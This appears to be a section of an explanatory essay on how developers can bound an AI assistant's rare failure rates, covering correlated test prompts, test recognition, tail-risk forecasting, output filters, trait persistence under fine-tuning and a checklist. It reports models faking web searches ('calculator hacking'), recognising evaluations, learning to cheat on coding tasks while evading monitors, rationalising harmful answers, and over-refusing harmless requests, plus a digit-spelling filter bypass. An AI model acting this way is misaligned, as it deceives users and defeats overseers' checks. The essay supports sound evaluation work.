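Like training examples that a model writes from a list of topics, test prompts are rarely independent, because developers tend to write them in families. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 variations each. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ measures how closely results from the same template agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as only about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290.

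A developer can't estimate ρ from a test run with no failures, because every result is the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that widens a score's margin of error when results within a group vary together, but the margin is zero if the model passes every prompt. The estimate has to come from an earlier model or a harder test that produced failures.

The prompts also differ from what users write. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Deliberately hard prompts may exaggerate the failure rate, but they can also miss what makes an assistant fail in practice. For example, if an assistant misleads people only near the end of long jobs, no number of single-message prompts can establish an upper limit on how often it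 does so.

Developers who already have users can test on real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier GPT-5 models, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. The predicted rates of bad conduct were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

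The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a kind of dishonesty in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to reduce. Very rare behaviours will be harder to deal with. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million.

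Another advantage of real conversations is that models don't easily recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. In the worst case, if a model recognised 99% of tests and was always honest when it did, only about 30 of 3,000 clean trials would be evidence about its conduct elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 10% instead of 0.1%.

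That is probably too pessimistic for current models, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while working. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples. But the developer can't fix the problem by adding more tests of the kind the model recognises.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear

A single reply to a test prompt either passes or fails, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it shows the bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

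For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts (10^−4), and the worst of 1,000 queries does so once in 100 (10^−2). Ten times as many queries halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce a dangerous answer once in 10 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in three. The developer can therefore predict a serious failure without having seen a query that fails more than 1% of the time.

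Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten most failure-prone queries in the test set and extended it. When they used 900 queries about dangerous substances to predict the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, the figure was 72%, and they underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but not for certifying a rate of one in a million. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, which isn't true when users adapt their attacks to the model. It also assumes that the ten worst test queries already follow the pattern of the extreme ones.

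Estimating how often a model fails takes many attempts when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts per request.

To reduce the number of samples needed, the team steered a model's activations to create a less safe copy, sampled replies from the copy, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy, but it requires the model's weights and a reliable judge.

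Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance was about one in a million, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. A developer who tests only one wording per situation could easily miss such failures.

Developers can also search for failures by having people or other models try many ways to make the assistant misbehave. This finds problems that random prompts would miss, but the share of attempts that succeed doesn't show how often the assistant will misbehave in actual use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss ones that do matter because the testers tried the wrong kinds of prompts.

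A search that finds no harmful conduct is evidence that a model is acceptable if the same search would have found it in a bad model. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that finds harmful conduct in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds shift 9 to 1 towards the model being acceptable. If it instead found harmful conduct in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would shift the odds by only 1.5 to 1. The developer therefore has to try the procedure on a model known to have the fault. An expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run one trial, not 100.

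In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the probability of rare failures by searching for prompts that cause them. Their method keeps the prompts that produce the worst replies in each round, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts that remain after four rounds represent about 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. That distribution consists of artificial prompts, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but don't predict failure rates in actual use. The team also tested for excessively long and repetitive replies, which are much easier to score than dishonesty.

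### When a prohibition needs less evidence

For some failures, the developer can avoid most of this testing by adding an explicit prohibition and a separate filter to enforce it. For example, if a shop's AI assistant must never reveal a customer's stored card number, a program can compare every reply with the stored numbers and block any match.

By testing the assistant alone, the developer needs about three million trials without a leak to show that it leaks a card number in fewer than one in a million uses. With a filter, a leak requires both the assistant and the filter to fail. The developer could check that the assistant leaks nothing in 3,000 trials and that the filter catches all of 3,000 replies that deliberately contain card numbers. Passing each test supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, these 6,000 trials support a combined rate below one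 in a million. For 95% confidence in both bounds at once, each test needs about 3,700 trials.

Testing the filter takes less data because the developer can produce violations on demand instead of waiting for the assistant to leak a number. The filter is also a simple program, so it behaves the same way in a test as in use.

The weak assumption here is that the two safeguards fail independently. A customer who persuades the assistant to spell the digits out as words may defeat both at once. If the filter misses a tenth of actual leaks, the combined bound is only 1 in 10,000. The 3,000 test replies should therefore include some that people obtained by attacking the assistant.

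This approach works when a checker can recognise a violation from the reply or a log, such as a card number or a false claim to have run a program. It doesn't work for care, or for a summary that misleads by omission, because the checker would have to know the user's interests or the assistant's beliefs. A second language model could try to judge such cases, but it may share the assistant's blind spots, in which case multiplying the two failure rates won't give the rate at which both models fail.

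A filter also blocks some harmless replies. Suppose it mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for violations, perhaps because some order numbers look like card numbers. At ten million uses a day, it would wrongly block about 10,000 replies. If 100 replies a day do contain a card number, 99% of the blocks are mistakes. A stricter filter would catch more leaks but also block more harmless replies.

The rule of three applies to these mistakes too. XSTest, a public test for excessive refusals, has 250 safe prompts. A system that refused none of them could still wrongly refuse up to 1.2% of harmless requests, or 120,000 a day at this scale. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 harmless examples, which a company with many users can easily collect. Whether these refusals are acceptable depends on the harm they do, which could range from a delayed order number to a death if the question is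 about a drug overdose.

### Whether the trait survives further training

Developers keep training their models, and customers often fine-tune them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that a little fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intended it to. Results from later experiments have been more mixed.

Rao and colleagues made their 40-example repair, which largely disappeared when they matched the lengths of the answers, as part of a longer cycle. After training the model on safe advice, they trained it on risky advice again. They also ran the cycle starting with safe advice. The first round of risky advice quickly misaligned the model, but the second had little effect, as if the repair had made the model resistant.

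When the answers were matched in length, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. Starting with safe advice didn't reliably protect it either. The apparent resistance therefore came largely from the length of the safe answers. The test was also narrow, with 50 answers to each of eight questions. If answers to the same question nearly always agree, those 400 answers give little more information than eight would.

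Stronger training may make a trait last better. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model towards beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it on bad health advice. Its scores on two broad alignment tests fell by 0.07 and 0.08, less than those of a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits made the difference, because a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

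A trait's strength before reinforcement learning could also affect whether it survives. Geodesic, a research group, explored this in toy models in July 2026. At each step, training changes a behaviour's underlying score in proportion to

(probability of the behaviour) × (its reward − the average reward)

If two behaviours earn the same reward, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, so its lead grows. Suppose a model completes a task out of honest motives in 6% of attempts, completes it to please the grader in 3%, and fails in the rest. Under these equations, once it succeeds in 90% of attempts, the split will be about 81% to 9%. The ratio will have grown from 2 to 1 to more than 9 to 1, even though the grader rewarded both motives equally.

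Even if a model starts out mostly honest, training can teach it to cheat when cheating earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's models, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model learns honest work first, but with enough training it ends up cheating. Chance also matters because real training uses a limited sample of attempts, so a few early successes for cheating can decide the outcome. Geodesic stresses that these models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

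In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train the open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules. In one experiment, it earned reward by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, and the character-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps, their rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the character-trained models for following their constitution on other prompts kept their rate to 65%. A model whose constitution didn't mention harm learned the behaviour about as slowly, so a rule against harm doesn't explain the slower learning.

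Character training also changed how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's, the character-trained models had reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. When the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks, character-trained models also learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. A developer who checks a model's reasoning for bad intent could therefore find misbehavior harder to catch if the model had been trained to have good principles.

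Some effects of the character training did last. After learning to answer the disguised requests, the character-trained models lied barely more on MASK than before, unlike the original model. After learning to cheat at coding, they still cheated less than the original on written tasks that didn't resemble the coding ones. So opposing rewards can override a trait on the tasks where they apply and leave much of it intact elsewhere. The benefits of Anthropic's document training also lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, but that reinforcement learning encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents.

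Keeping the original examples in later training may help preserve the trait. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulated simple learners that first learned restraint from people and then earned reward only for completing tasks. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke the learned limits more than 99% of the time after five further exposures to each situation. A network that kept training on all its past data did so about 12% of the time after 21 exposures. Keeping all past data also preserved bad habits when the task-only training came first, and that network still broke the limits about 10% of the time after a much longer period of learning from people. These learners are far simpler than language models, but mixing old character data into new training is easy enough to try.

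### A checklist for judging the claim

Suppose a company announces that its assistant is honest because it gave no dishonest replies in 1,000 tests. Someone deciding whether to believe this could check the following:

1. **The definition.** Ask what counted as dishonest, and whether misleading omissions did. Have two people label a sample of replies separately, because labels they often disagree on can't confirm a low error rate.
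2. **The bound.** Even if all 1,000 trials were independent, the failure rate could be 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Ask how many templates the prompts came from, and recalculate.
3. **The grader.** Mix known lies into the transcripts and count how many the grader catches.
4. **The control.** Look for a copy of the model with the same amount of ordinary training. If it scores as well, the character training may have added nothing.
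5. **The situations.** Check that some tests used tasks, formats and roles absent from the training data, and that some came from real conversations.
6. **The motive.** Find cases where an honest reply would score badly with the usual grader. If there are none, the results can't separate honesty from pleasing the grader.
7. **Recognition.** Ask how often the model can tell these tests from real use, and whether it behaves differently when it can.
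8. **The search.** If a team looked for failures and found none, ask whether the same methods exposed a model that was known to lie.
9. **Side effects.** Compare accuracy, warmth and wrongful refusals before and after training.
10. **The version.** Make sure the company tested the model it released, after the last round of training and with the instructions customers will use. Repeat the tests after every update.
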